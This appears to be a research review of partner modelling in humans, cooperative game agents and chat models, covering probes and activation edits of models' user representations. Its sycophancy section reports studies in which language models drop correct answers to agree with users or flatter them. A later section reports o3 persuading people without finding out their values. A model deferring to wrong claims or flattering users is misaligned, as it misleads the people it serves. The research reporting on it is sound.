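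It is uncertain how often conversation requires a model of the partner. Bovet and colleagues reviewed 23 studies that used matching tasks and found a lack of evidence on whether theory of mind plays any part in these tasks. In *Models of Reference*, van Deemter, Krahmer and colleagues (2016) discuss an experiment in which adults with autism were less likely than others to adapt their descriptions to a partner, but the differences were subtle. If adapting to a partner usually depended on elaborate reasoning about minds, people who find such reasoning difficult should have much more trouble with it than these adults did.

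### Letting the listener help

When A met D, she could not have known from her own earlier conversations that D called the figure "the anchor". She suggested a jumping person and a candle. When neither worked, she listed the triangles and the rectangle. D asked, "You can't make a picture out of it?" A tried a letter E on its side, and then happened to suggest an anchor, which D accepted at once.

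Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs think that people refer to things in this way all the time. A speaker offers a phrase, and the partners repair it, expand it or replace it until both accept it, trying to keep their total effort low. Clark (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, adds that the listener has to guide the speaker by showing whether he is attending and understanding. With this help, the speaker doesn't need to predict which words will work. She can make a reasonable guess and watch what happens, much as the value learner in Rock, Paper, Scissors tried moves and kept the one that worked. Unlike the learner, she can find out what was wrong with a guess, because the listener can ask a question. Horton and Brennan point out that a wrong guess usually does little harm, and that a speaker who plans too long may lose her partner's attention.

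Speakers rely on feedback from listeners. Galati and Brennan cite earlier work by Schober in which people shortened their repeated descriptions much less when they spoke to a silent listener, an imaginary one or a tape recorder. Most speakers probably combine feedback with some judgment beforehand of what the listener knows. In a game that Leung studied, the length of parents' descriptions reflected both what they believed their child knew and how accurately the child had been responding.

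A smooth conversation is therefore poor evidence of what the speaker foresaw. The same is true when a language model adapts to a user who keeps asking for simpler answers. The speaker's first words to a new partner are better evidence, because the partner hasn't replied yet. A's first words to D suggest she foresaw that the short name might fail, but not which name would work.

Feedback also fails when the listener doesn't notice a problem or doesn't show it. If a matcher says "got it" and picks up the wrong card, the director has no reason to say more. To prevent that mistake, she would have to predict which card he would think she meant.

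## Cooking-game agents that came to represent their partners

A speaker's record of her listener is hidden in her brain, but researchers can read every number in an artificial agent's memory. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) used this access in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* to study whether an agent that learns only to do a job well with varied partners comes to represent those partners, even if no part of it was built to do so.

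They used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. Someone has to put ingredients in a pot, and once the soup is ready, someone has to fetch a bowl, fill it and deliver it. The team scores for every soup it delivers.

The agent was a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one moment to the next, in this case a list of 128 numbers. At each step the network combined the list with what the agent could see, chose an action and updated the list. The designers reserved none of these numbers for information about the partner. The agent learned from rewards for delivering soup and, early in training, for steps towards it such as putting onions in the pot. It received no reward for predicting or identifying its partner.

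Each partner could do two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving soup, and partners differed in how fast they did each. One might act every second step when preparing but only every fourth step when serving. The agent had an extra action that set the partner's job. It did not know the partner's speeds, so it had to work out from the game which job suited that partner.

### Cooking with strangers

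Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this agent with three others, each of which lacked one thing.

| Agent | Memory | Training partners | Sets partner's job | How well probes read partner's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | yes | many | yes | best |
| Single partner | yes | one | yes | less well |
| No influence | yes | many | no | worst |
| No memory | no | many | yes | no memory to read |

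The full version made more soup with new partners than the agent without memory or the one trained with a single partner did. Its partners also spent more of their time on whichever job they did faster, so it was fitting the jobs to the partners. However, the new partners were similar to the training partners. They used the same two job-specific networks, at new combinations of speeds.

The researchers then trained linear probes to predict a partner's speed at each job from the agent's memory. At the start of a game, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Their accuracy rose during the game for all three agents with memory, most for the full version and least for the agent that couldn't set its partner's job.

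In a second experiment, the partner changed in the middle of a game. For 300 steps it was fast at one job and slow at the other, and then its speeds swapped. Soup production recovered after the swap, and the agent moved the partner mostly to the other job. The agent's memory came to resemble its memory in games where the partner had the new speeds throughout. This agent had met such swaps in training, though it couldn't tell when or whether one would happen, so the experiment shows that it had learned to keep its information up to date, but not that an agent trained only with unchanging partners would do the same.

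In a third experiment, each agent perceived only its own position, the direction it faced and what it was holding, so it could not see its partner. The partners always prepared ingredients and ranged from competent to completely random. With new partners, agents that had trained with a variety of partners made an average of 9.43 soups a game, compared with 5.8 for agents that had trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. An agent could presumably judge its partner by results, such as whether the agent got any soup from the pot. Mon-Williams and colleagues describe this as partner modelling too, but their evidence is the number of soups made, which shows that the agents adapted but not what form their information about their partners took.

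### When a partner is worth remembering

Information about a partner is worth storing only if some choice depends on it. That would explain why the agent stored so little about its many different partners when it couldn't set their jobs.

Suppose a partner takes two minutes to do one job and four to do the other, and is equally likely to be faster at either. The agent takes three minutes at both and does whichever job the partner isn't doing. If the partner has its faster job, the agent is the bottleneck and the team makes 20 soups an hour. If the partner has its slower job, the team makes 15. An agent that assigns the jobs blindly averages 17.5, so knowing the partner's faster job is worth 2.5 soups an hour. In general, if R(a, θ) is the reward for choice *a* with a partner of type θ, the value of knowing the type is

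E[maxₐ R(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[R(a, θ)].

If somebody else assigns the jobs, the agent has no choice to make, so the two terms are equal and the information has no value. This is a practical case of Nayebi's theorem, under which an agent's memory must distinguish two partners only when the agent should bet differently on them.

The agent's own speed mattered for the same reason. Mon-Williams and colleagues found that a faster agent learned a policy that ignored the partner's abilities, while a slower one struggled to learn a good policy, so they chose a speed in between. They also trained five versions of each agent in each kitchen and kept the one that scored best. So partner representations can arise from task reward alone, but the experiment doesn't show that they usually do.

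Influence over a partner is probably only one of the things that can make information about that partner useful. The blind agents' partners had only one job, so the agents had no tasks to assign, but an agent could still do more of the work itself when its partner was very bad at that job.

### What the probes could have been reading

The agent that trained with a single partner complicates the simplest reading of these results. Its partner's speeds never varied during training, so it did not need to learn to track them. Yet probes could decode the speeds of new partners from its memory, and did so more accurately than from the memory of the agent that had trained with many partners but could not direct them. Some of this information seems to result simply from having a memory, because a recurrent network keeps traces of recent events, and events unfold differently when the partner is slow.

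This is more likely because the researchers gave each probe the average of the agent's memory over all the steps so far. If a memory recorded only whether the partner had just acted, its average would be 0.5 for a partner that acts every second step and 0.25 for one that acts every fourth step. A probe could read the partner's speed from that average even though the memory at any single step doesn't contain it. The agent has no access to the average and has to choose its actions from its current memory. Probes trained on the memory at single steps would be a fairer test of what information the agent has.

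The full version's memory may also contain information about its own decisions. If it keeps a partner on serving, a probe could use that information to predict that the partner serves quickly. The agent without influence makes no such decisions, so this might explain part of the difference between the two.

The behavioural result still stands. The full version gave new partners the right jobs more often than the agent without memory, so its memory must have held something useful. But the agent might need only a simple rule, which is to remember how quickly soup is coming under the present arrangement and give the partner the other job when it comes too slowly. An agent following this rule would tend to leave partners on their faster jobs, and it would recover when their speeds swapped. Its memory would carry implicit partner information, but a slow stove could produce the same memory as a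 slow partner.

A causal intervention could help settle this. A researcher could change "fast at preparing" to "fast at serving" in the agent's memory, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the agent reassigned the partner and took over the other job. Mon-Williams and colleagues report no such edit, but they suggest copying an agent's memory from the end of one game to the start of another with the same partner. That would test whether the memory is useful in a new game, but it would replace all 128 numbers at once, so it couldn't show that the agent keeps information about the partner in a separate state.

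### Two attempts to change the memory

The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes a small experiment that shows why it matters to edit an agent's memory as well as probe it. Two agents had to reach separate goals through three narrow corridors without colliding, and neither knew the other's goal. A probe of one agent's memory could identify the corridor its partner was heading for. The probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.344 at the start, which is about chance, to 0.903 by the fifth step. The experimenter then added the probe's direction for a particular corridor to the agent's memory during play. The agent's next choice shifted slightly, but its longer-run behaviour did not change. The edit had more effect than a random one for only one of the three corridors.

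This result shows that a probe can succeed where the corresponding edit fails. The agent may still have used its partner's intentions, because the direction that best predicts a corridor need not be the one that the rest of the network responds to, and the post suggests that the agent may have spread the information across many dimensions. A test that stops after one move can also miss the main effect of an edit. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a changed action alters the history on which later decisions depend.

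The edit worked much better in a simpler setting. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, to predict the outputs of two interacting agents. Each agent was a small random machine with a few hidden states, and its outputs influenced the other's. An ideal observer would track the probability of each hidden state of each machine. Probes recovered these probabilities almost perfectly from the network's activity, where each machine's probabilities occupied a separate part.

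The researchers then replaced the part for one machine with its counterpart from a different sequence. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way from their unedited values to the values implied by the new probabilities. This is strong evidence that each agent has a distinct, changeable state. Separate estimates are also much more compact, needing 40 dimensions for five agents of one type, while a single joint estimate could need 9⁵ − 1, or 59,048.

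The cooking agents may not have had the same arrangement, since the transformers only observed and their training rewarded prediction directly. Even in the transformers, the edits didn't work well for every kind of machine. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid one machine's outputs, an ideal observer could no longer keep the two sets of probabilities separate, and the networks needed more dimensions. A cooking agent that can't see its partner may face a similar difficulty.

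### Inferring a partner from context

Varied partners also matter in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues trained agents in games played half against other learners and half against randomly drawn fixed strategies. The agents received no label identifying the opponent, but learned to infer its type during the game and move towards the best reply.

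Agents trained this way ended up cooperating with each other. Agents that met only one other learner defected, and so did agents told at the start who their opponent was. According to Weis and colleagues, an agent that adapts to its opponent can be pushed into cooperating on unfair terms. When two agents push each other, they teach each other to cooperate.

One of the researchers' two training methods included predicting the opponent's moves, so its results don't show that partner models arise unprompted. The other method used reward alone, as in the cooking study, and also led to cooperation, but the researchers did not examine the agents' internal states. Each fixed strategy depended only on the previous round, so an agent could have identified it by tallying how the opponent responded to each of the four possible outcomes.

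Training with varied partners doesn't always teach an agent to adapt. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on recorded games with 80 partners, then paired them with partners that followed hand-written rules. The games used a harder version of Overcooked, where each cook sees only part of the kitchen. In familiar kitchens, two standard methods scored 8.1 and 7.4 on average, while an agent that acted at random scored 7.4. Much of that score came from partners that could manage alone. The transformers showed almost no improvement over 100 games with the same partner, and longer histories, larger networks and a recurrent memory made little difference.

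Jing and colleagues report that the failure persisted with new partners of the kind used in training, which suggests that it didn't arise just because the partners were too unlike the ones in training. It may also have arisen because the transformers learned from recordings, while Mon-Williams and colleagues' agents practised with live partners and could redirect them with a single action. No experiment has yet separated these explanations. Jing and colleagues recommend building agents with explicit modules for inferring what a partner is like.

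### What a dedicated module adds

Training an agent to predict its partner's experience can make it learn about the partner even when the task reward gives it little reason to. In *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020) trained a module to reconstruct the partner's observations and actions from only the agent's own. The policy received the module's summary, a short list of numbers, as an extra input. Agents with the module generally earned higher rewards than recurrent agents without one, and in some cases did about as well as agents that could observe the partner's experience directly.

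Researchers know where to find this summary and can edit it, but it can include facts about the environment as well as the partner. Training also requires a record of what the partner saw, which is easy to get from a program and hard to get from a person.

Sometimes an agent has to seek out information about its partner. In one kitchen in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the agent could watch its partner only by going into another room, which earned no immediate reward. Agents trained on task reward alone soon learned to stay where they were. The researchers added a temporary reward equal to the probability that the agent's identification module assigned to the correct partner. This made watching worthwhile, and their agents adapted faster and scored higher than agents trained by earlier methods.

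An explicit model can also carry over to new tasks. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, describe a partner by a list of yes-or-no capabilities. Their program simulates how the team would have behaved with different combinations of these capabilities, keeps the combinations that match what happened, and uses them to plan the next task. A partner's inability to carry heavy objects matters for tidying a house as well as for cooking. Mon-Williams and colleagues tested their agents only at making soup, so we don't know whether what the agents learned about a partner could help with other tasks. People are harder to fit than programs because they often don't follow the single best plan. Using 225 recordings of 15 people playing Overcooked, Tisnikar and colleagues got much better estimates by comparing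 each person's actions with a range of plausible plans instead of just the best one.

Modules can be trained to represent intentions and beliefs as well as abilities. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses labelled examples to train a network to recognise intentions in Overcooked, such as picking up an onion. The best-known system of this sort is ToMnet, which Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues trained to predict how other agents would move around a simple grid (*Machine Theory of Mind*, 2018). One part summarised an agent's behaviour in past episodes, another its behaviour so far in the current episode, and a third used both summaries to predict what it would do next. Some of the agents could see only part of the grid and so could be wrong about where things were. ToMnet learned to predict the actions that followed from these mistakes, and with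 further training it could also predict the false beliefs themselves. However, it only observed the agents and never had to cooperate or compete with them.

The cooking agents had no comparable reason to learn about beliefs, because they only needed to track how their partners differed in speed or competence.

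## What chat models represent about their users

A chatbot's users differ in many more ways than the cooking agents' partners, and they reveal a lot about themselves without stating it. Suppose someone asks which camera to take to a granddaughter's school play and complains that the old one had too many buttons. If the chatbot recommends a simple camera, it may have estimated the user's age and skill or, like the shop assistant, only learned which replies suit which words.

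Researchers have trained probes to read users' traits from the internal activity of language models, and some have changed a model's replies by editing that activity. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of this work introduced the trait into the conversation through a plain statement or a stereotypical cue. The paper's method starts from natural conversations and looks for a compact state that researchers can read and rewrite. This method provides the best evidence that chat models have separable partner models, although it may create some of what it finds.

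### A message between two copies

A language model processes text in layers. At each word, every layer passes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, to the next layer. In the three models that Holmov and colleagues studied, this list has 4,096 numbers. Belief Self-Distillation tries to compress whatever the model has inferred about the user into 128 numbers.

1. The researchers show the model a conversation, ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, and record the probability it gives each answer. They vary the wording and the order of the options and average the results.
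2. One copy of the model, the teacher, reads the conversation without any questions. The researchers take its hidden state at the last word, from a single layer.
3. A "read map" compresses these 4,096 numbers to 128.
4. A second copy, the student, sees a question about the user but not the conversation. A "write map" turns the 128 numbers back into 4,096 and adds them to the student's hidden state.
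5. The student answers. The researchers adjust the two maps, but never the model itself, to bring the student's answers closer to the ones they recorded in step 1.

The quantity they minimise is

L = E[ Σᵥ b(v) log( b(v) / b̂(v) ) ].

Here b(v) is the probability that the model gave to answer *v* after reading the conversation, b̂(v) is the probability that the student gives it, and E is the average over conversations and questions. The loss is the average mismatch between the two sets of probabilities. If the model gives an 80% probability that a user went to university, the mismatch is about 0.19 when the student gives 50%, about 0.83 when it gives 20%, and zero when it gives 80%. Since the student doesn't have access to the conversation, it can match the model's answers only if the 128 numbers contain relevant information.

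The questions covered 13 attributes. Five were demographic, such as gender, education and income, and the other eight included the user's mood, intentions and trust in AI. The method aims to capture the answers the model would generate about the user, so it doesn't check whether they are true.

Separate probes could read the model's answers from the 128 numbers almost as well as from the whole hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B their F1 scores averaged 0.67 and 0.70, compared with 0.32 for random numbers. Holmov and colleagues also tested whether the 128 numbers could be used to change the answers. For example, they calculated the average difference between users the model took for men and users it took for women, then added this difference to the model's activity through the write map. They tried 86 such changes on 50 conversations each and compared them with equally strong edits made directly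 to the hidden state or in a random direction.

| Model | Answers flipped through the 128 numbers | Answers flipped by editing the raw hidden state | Answers flipped by a random edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The researchers also tried the older approach of planting sentences such as "I don't have much money" before ordinary requests and training probes on the model's activity. In Llama, these probes had an F1 score of 0.99 on new requests with planted sentences, but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where guessing would score about 0.34. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on both. A probe can evidently score very well by detecting that users have said they are poor, and be of little use when they haven't. Part of the drop may have another cause, since the right answers were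 based on the planted sentences in one test and on the model's own opinions in the other.

### Finding a user model or building a channel

Training rewards the two maps for transmitting the answers by any route. The 128 numbers might encode evidence rather than a conclusion. For example, if they encoded "this person asked about wedding dresses", the student could guess the user's gender even if the teacher never had. The write map might also push the student directly towards the option "female" without affecting anything that the model uses in conversation. The comparison between 78% and 21% also overstates the method's advantage, because the main test used the same kind of multiple-choice questions as training, and a channel built for these questions should outperform an edit that wasn't.

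The reading half of the method is less open to this objection because the read map can only add and subtract weighted copies of the teacher's numbers, so it can't do much reasoning. Whatever it extracts was already in those numbers in a simple form before anyone asked a question about the user.

The most useful evidence for the writing half comes from behaviour that the maps were not trained to change. With the prompt held fixed, edits changed the protagonist of a story and which film the model recommended. These are single examples, not counts, but a channel that only carried multiple-choice answers would not be expected to produce them. Holmov and colleagues also found that a model's refusals depend partly on the intentions it attributes to the user.

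The researchers also found some agreement between models. They moved users' vectors from one model to another, using a rotation to line up the two sets of 128 numbers. When the models had disagreed about a user, the second model's probe then gave the first model's answer 53–54% of the time, compared with 30% after a random rotation. Arbitrary channels would be unlikely to match this well, but the researchers trained all the maps on the same questions and conversations, which could explain some of the match.

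So the information about the user seems to be real, and the model can respond to it in more than one way, but it is less clear that the model ordinarily uses it. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested whether information that can be read from a model also affects its answers. It studied six sizes of a model called Pythia at eight points in their training, on simple tasks that had nothing to do with users. A probe could read the relevant information almost perfectly at every size from the earliest point, 1,000 steps into training. But pushing the model's activity along the direction the probe had found made no clear difference to its answers in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training step, and made them worse in four others.

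Xun doesn't conclude that steering these models is impossible, because the best direction for reading may not be the best for writing, as in the experiment with three corridors. The results for Llama support this, since editing the raw hidden state did little better than a random edit, while the learned write map did very well. So if steering along a reading direction fails, that is weak evidence that the model ignores the information. Success with a trained write map shows that the model *can* respond to the information, but not that it normally does. Researchers could test whether it normally does by erasing the 128-number state during an ordinary conversation and checking whether the chatbot still recommends the simple camera.

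### When one edit changes other traits

Changing one attribute in Llama also flipped, on average, 37% of the model's answers about the other 12. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) call an edit complete if it changes its target property and selective if it leaves unrelated properties alone. By these standards, an edit that flips 78% of the intended answers and 37% of the others is fairly complete but not very selective.

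Khorasani and colleagues work on grammar, however, where it is clear which properties are unrelated. Making the subject of a sentence plural should change the verb but not any other noun. People's traits, by contrast, are correlated. If the camera shop assistant learned that a customer was 12, she should also lower her estimates of his income and education. A partner model that never revised other traits when one changed would be a poor one.

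Some of the leakage looks less sensible than that. The directions for good intentions, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a friendly manner were nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 would mean identical), even though a user can distrust AI and still be polite. The model may represent users on a single rough scale from troublesome to pleasant. The training data may also have exaggerated the overlap, because more than half of the conversations were adversarial prompts, in which bad intentions and a hostile manner might often occur together.

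An average of 37% could result from either sensible revision or a clumsy edit. It would be better to compare the effects of edits with how the model's estimates vary together in natural conversations. If its estimates of users' income and education rise and fall together, then editing the income estimate should move the education estimate by a similar amount. Editing the estimate of a user's continent should hardly affect the estimate of whether they tolerate mistakes.

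This kind of leakage is stronger evidence against 13 separate states than against a single tangled model of the user. If "beginner" and "on a budget" always changed together in the camera shop assistant's note about her customer, the note would still be separable from her memory of the prices, as long as that memory stayed the same. Editing the user's represented income would count against even a single user model if it also changed the chat model's answers about the price of a camera or the capital of France. The 37% figure doesn't test for this, because it covers only questions about the user.

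### Traits of users and beliefs of story characters

All 13 attributes describe what users are like, how they feel or what they want, and none describes what they believe.

The evidence that language models track beliefs comes mostly from stories. In the classic example, Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which probes on two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, could read both where the chocolate was and where a character like Maxi would think it was. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zhu and others showed, also in 2024, that editing such states substantially changed models' performance on tests of theory of mind. *Agentic Large Language Models* also reports that a model's representation of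 the truth is fairly stable, but its representation of other people's beliefs shifts with changes of wording that shouldn't matter.

Prakash and colleagues worked out the mechanism in more detail, mainly in Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other is doing. The task is to state what Carla believes is in the cup. The model appears to give each character, container and drink an internal tag for whether it came first or second. At the word "coffee", it stores the tags for Carla and the cup alongside the tag for the drink. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model finds where their tags are stored and retrieves the drink's tag, "second". It then uses that tag to find the second drink and retrieves the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call these retrieval steps lookbacks.

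To test this, they used a second story with new drinks and the order reversed, so that the right answer was tea and tea came first. They copied the model's hidden state at the end of the second story's question into its run on the first story. When they copied it at a late layer, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, because it had already retrieved the word by that layer. At a middle layer, the model consistently answered "beer", which was the right answer to neither question. The copied state must have contained the tag "first", and the first drink in the original story was beer. This causal intervention confirmed a surprising prediction, and a vague association between Carla and coffee would not easily explain the result.

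The lookbacks so far link people, containers and drinks, and a model could use the same method to remember who owned which cup. A third lookback is closer to tracking beliefs. When the story says that one character can see the other, the model forms another tag, which seems to let it combine what the two characters did. When the researchers copied this information from another story, the model's answer about what a character believed changed from "unknown" to the right drink. But the instructions had told the model to answer "unknown" when a character was unaware of something. The characters were also ignorant rather than mistaken, so Quillien and Taylor-Davies's two-valued observer, which can't represent false beliefs, might have done just as well. Prakash and colleagues did, however, find the lookbacks in a second set of stories.

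A live user resembles a story character in some ways. Suppose a shop's chatbot checks the stock and finds that the last camera has just sold, but the user hasn't seen this and still thinks he can buy it. A model could in principle handle the user and the stock record as it handles Bob and Carla. However, no sentence in the conversation states that the user can't see the stock record, and the chatbot would have to infer his other beliefs from remarks such as "I need at least 50 megapixels". Nobody asks the chatbot what the user believes, either, and in the stories that kind of question triggers the lookbacks.

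The story experiments therefore show that models can retrieve a character's belief on request, but not that they track a user's beliefs and act on them unprompted. Researchers could test for this with the same kind of intervention. They could copy the model's activity from a conversation in which the user had seen the stock record into one in which he hadn't, and check whether the chatbot stopped telling him that the camera was gone.

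### Does agreeing with users require a model of them?

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to defer to its user too readily, for example by giving up a right answer when the user prefers a wrong one. People usually blame it on training for user approval. Sycophancy is a useful test case because a model that considered who its users were should defer more to experts than to beginners.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found almost no such difference. They prefaced multiple-choice questions with statements like "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong answer. Seven small models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. When the user also claimed to be at a beginner, intermediate or expert level, the claimed level changed the agreement rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden states for the three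 levels largely overlapped. The obvious explanation is a context-conditioned heuristic, in which the words "I believe the right answer is B" make B more likely, whoever says them.

This is good evidence about what triggers agreement, but weaker evidence about what the models represent. Wang and colleagues compared hidden states at the final layer, where the model is about to name a letter, but the model may represent the user's expertise in earlier layers. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) point out in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* that Wang and colleagues also assigned areas of expertise at random. A user might claim to know about machine learning and then give an opinion on school biology, in which case it is sensible to ignore the claim.

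Joswin and colleagues gave three small models medical exam questions with a hint that someone with medical training favoured a certain wrong answer. The hint did little harm when that person was a first-year medical student, but when it was a board-certified physician, accuracy fell from roughly 60% to 15% in Llama, 29% in Qwen and 34% in Gemma. So the models do distinguish levels of authority in some settings. However, the prompt attributed the hint to a third person, not the user, so the experiment doesn't show that models distinguish their users' levels of expertise in the same way.

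In the same experiment, Joswin and colleagues found no sign of a general state for authority that they could edit. For each question, they measured how the hidden state changed when the hint came from the physician instead of the student. Adding that change back for the same question made the student's hint almost as harmful as the physician's. Adding the average change across all questions did almost nothing, although it should have worked if a single state meant "an expert said this" for any question. However, they made these edits at a late layer, where the influence of authority may already have merged with the answer to a particular question.

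Models are also more likely to change their answer when they are less confident in it. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked models the same question many times and then suggested a different answer. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7% of the time if it had always given the same answer, and 77% of the time if its answers had varied. Most models also switched more often when the suggestion came from a relevant expert, who was again someone other than the user.

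*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tests four more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, and argues that people have overstated the user's role. The models followed a false claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, than when it came from the user. They followed the user about equally often whether they were told that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. If they had been trying to please the user, hiding the answer from the user should have made them follow the user less often. The user still has some special influence, because the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

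Shapira and colleagues also identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported agreement with mistaken users in two small open models, and set them to zero. The models then agreed with users less, but they accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Their general abilities hardly changed. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same.

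Factual sycophancy therefore seems to be mostly a response to claims in the conversation, not to a model of the person making them. It is more flexible than a fixed reaction to "I believe", because models give more weight to sources with better track records. The models may have an intervening variable for credibility, since expert status, past accuracy and tool results all have similar effects. But these experiments measured only one kind of response, whether the model changed its answer, so they can't show that a single state produces it.

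The case for a user model is stronger when the user wants advice or reassurance. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) asked models what they assumed about people who had written in with personal problems. The most common two-word phrase in the answers was "seeking validation". The researchers then trained probes to read these assumptions from the models' internal activity, and used the probes' directions to make replies more or less flattering. Most edits worked as expected, but the one for "this user wants objectivity" had the opposite effect, so that direction evidently represented something other than what it was labeled as.

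The link between stated assumptions and replies also looks weaker in later work. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that Cheng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between assuming that a user wanted emotional support and giving a validating reply. Its own test, with a different model and set of questions, found 0.31. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that this social sycophancy shares a mechanism with factual sycophancy, so a model could use an estimate of what the user wants for one and not the other.

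Political opinions may be another case in which models draw on an estimate of the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that extra information about a user makes models echo the user's political outlook more, but only when they can accurately infer that outlook from the information. This result is consistent with models first inferring the user's politics and then writing to suit, but also with the revealing remarks prompting a matching reply directly. The scrub-jays posed the same logical problem. Researchers can try to edit a model's estimate of its user's politics without changing the user's remarks, whereas they could not edit the jays' memories.

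## Persuasion by a model that did not find out what its target believed

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model would find out what people cared about before trying to persuade them. The model asked very few questions and still persuaded about half of them, although persuasion seems to call for a model of the partner. For example, someone who wants a friend to become vegan could talk about animals, the climate or quick recipes, and it would help to know which of these the friend cares about.

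Moore and colleagues distinguish two kinds of theory of mind. An agent with *causal* theory of mind understands mental states as causes of behaviour. It can work out that a friend who loves animals, but doesn't know how farmers keep hens, might change her diet if she knew. An agent with *associative* theory of mind has only learned which behaviour tends to go with which signs of a mental state, for example that people look for things where they last saw them. This is close to the distinction between an intervening variable and a set of context-conditioned heuristics. When an agent uses the causal kind in a conversation to plan how to change somebody's mind, Moore and colleagues call it *planning theory of mind*.

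### Two useful facts out of nine

In the game, a persuader and a target exchange messages about three proposals, for instance on AI policy. Each proposal may raise, lower or not affect three things: the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader wants the target to choose proposal A. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the target knows only five.

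In Moore and colleagues' example, the target likes safety, speed and trust, and at first prefers proposal C. It doesn't know that A speeds up development, that C makes models less safe, or that B speeds up development and raises trust. Suppose the target gives a proposal one point for each of the three things the proposal raises and subtracts one for each it lowers. Suppose also that the facts the target already knows give C one point and the others none.

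| Facts the persuader discloses | A | B | C | Target chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C, because it keeps its first choice in a tie |
| The same, and C makes models less safe | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader has to disclose the right two facts and keep quiet about B. The right two depend on what the target knows and likes, and the persuader can't take a fact back. A persuader who disclosed facts at random would win at most 7.5% of games.

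The persuader could see what the target knew and liked in the *revealed* condition, but had to ask or guess in the *hidden* condition. The persuaders were either people or o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025.

In the first experiment, the target was a bot. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and only facts about the proposals could change its choice. In the second, people played the same role, with likes and dislikes assigned by the researchers and a bonus for choosing well. In the third, people kept their own values, which the researchers estimated with a survey. The table shows how often the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal.

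| Target | o3, hidden | o3, revealed | People, hidden | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People playing a role | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

When the bot's mind was hidden, o3 did no better than chance, but when it was revealed, o3 won about three times as often as people did. With human targets, o3 did well even when their minds were hidden, although it asked them far fewer questions than it had asked the bot.

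| Target, hidden condition | o3's questions per game | o3's disclosures | People's questions | People's disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 4.7 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| People playing a role | 0.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| People with their own values | 0.6 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

Moore and colleagues also calculated what the bot would have chosen if it had received the messages that persuaders sent to people. In the hidden condition of the second experiment, o3's messages persuaded people in 51% of games but would have persuaded the bot in only 2%. In the third experiment, with both conditions combined, the figures were 66% and 12%. So o3's success with people mostly did not come from finding the right two facts.

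It wasn't winning by tricking people into bad choices either, at least in the second experiment. The role-players made the choice the bot would have made in 61% of games, an equally good one in 20%, and a better one in 19%. Ties explain part of this. In the second row of the example, A and C have one point each, so the bot stays with C, but a person might switch to A to oblige the persuader, who then needs only one fact instead of two.

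### From "did not ask" to "did not model"

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 shows no evidence of planning theory of mind and probably relies on associations. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) made this argument more directly about an earlier model, o1-preview, in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* They reason that a persuader with an accurate model of its target would know which questions to ask, so language models, which rarely asked them, probably don't model other agents as people do.

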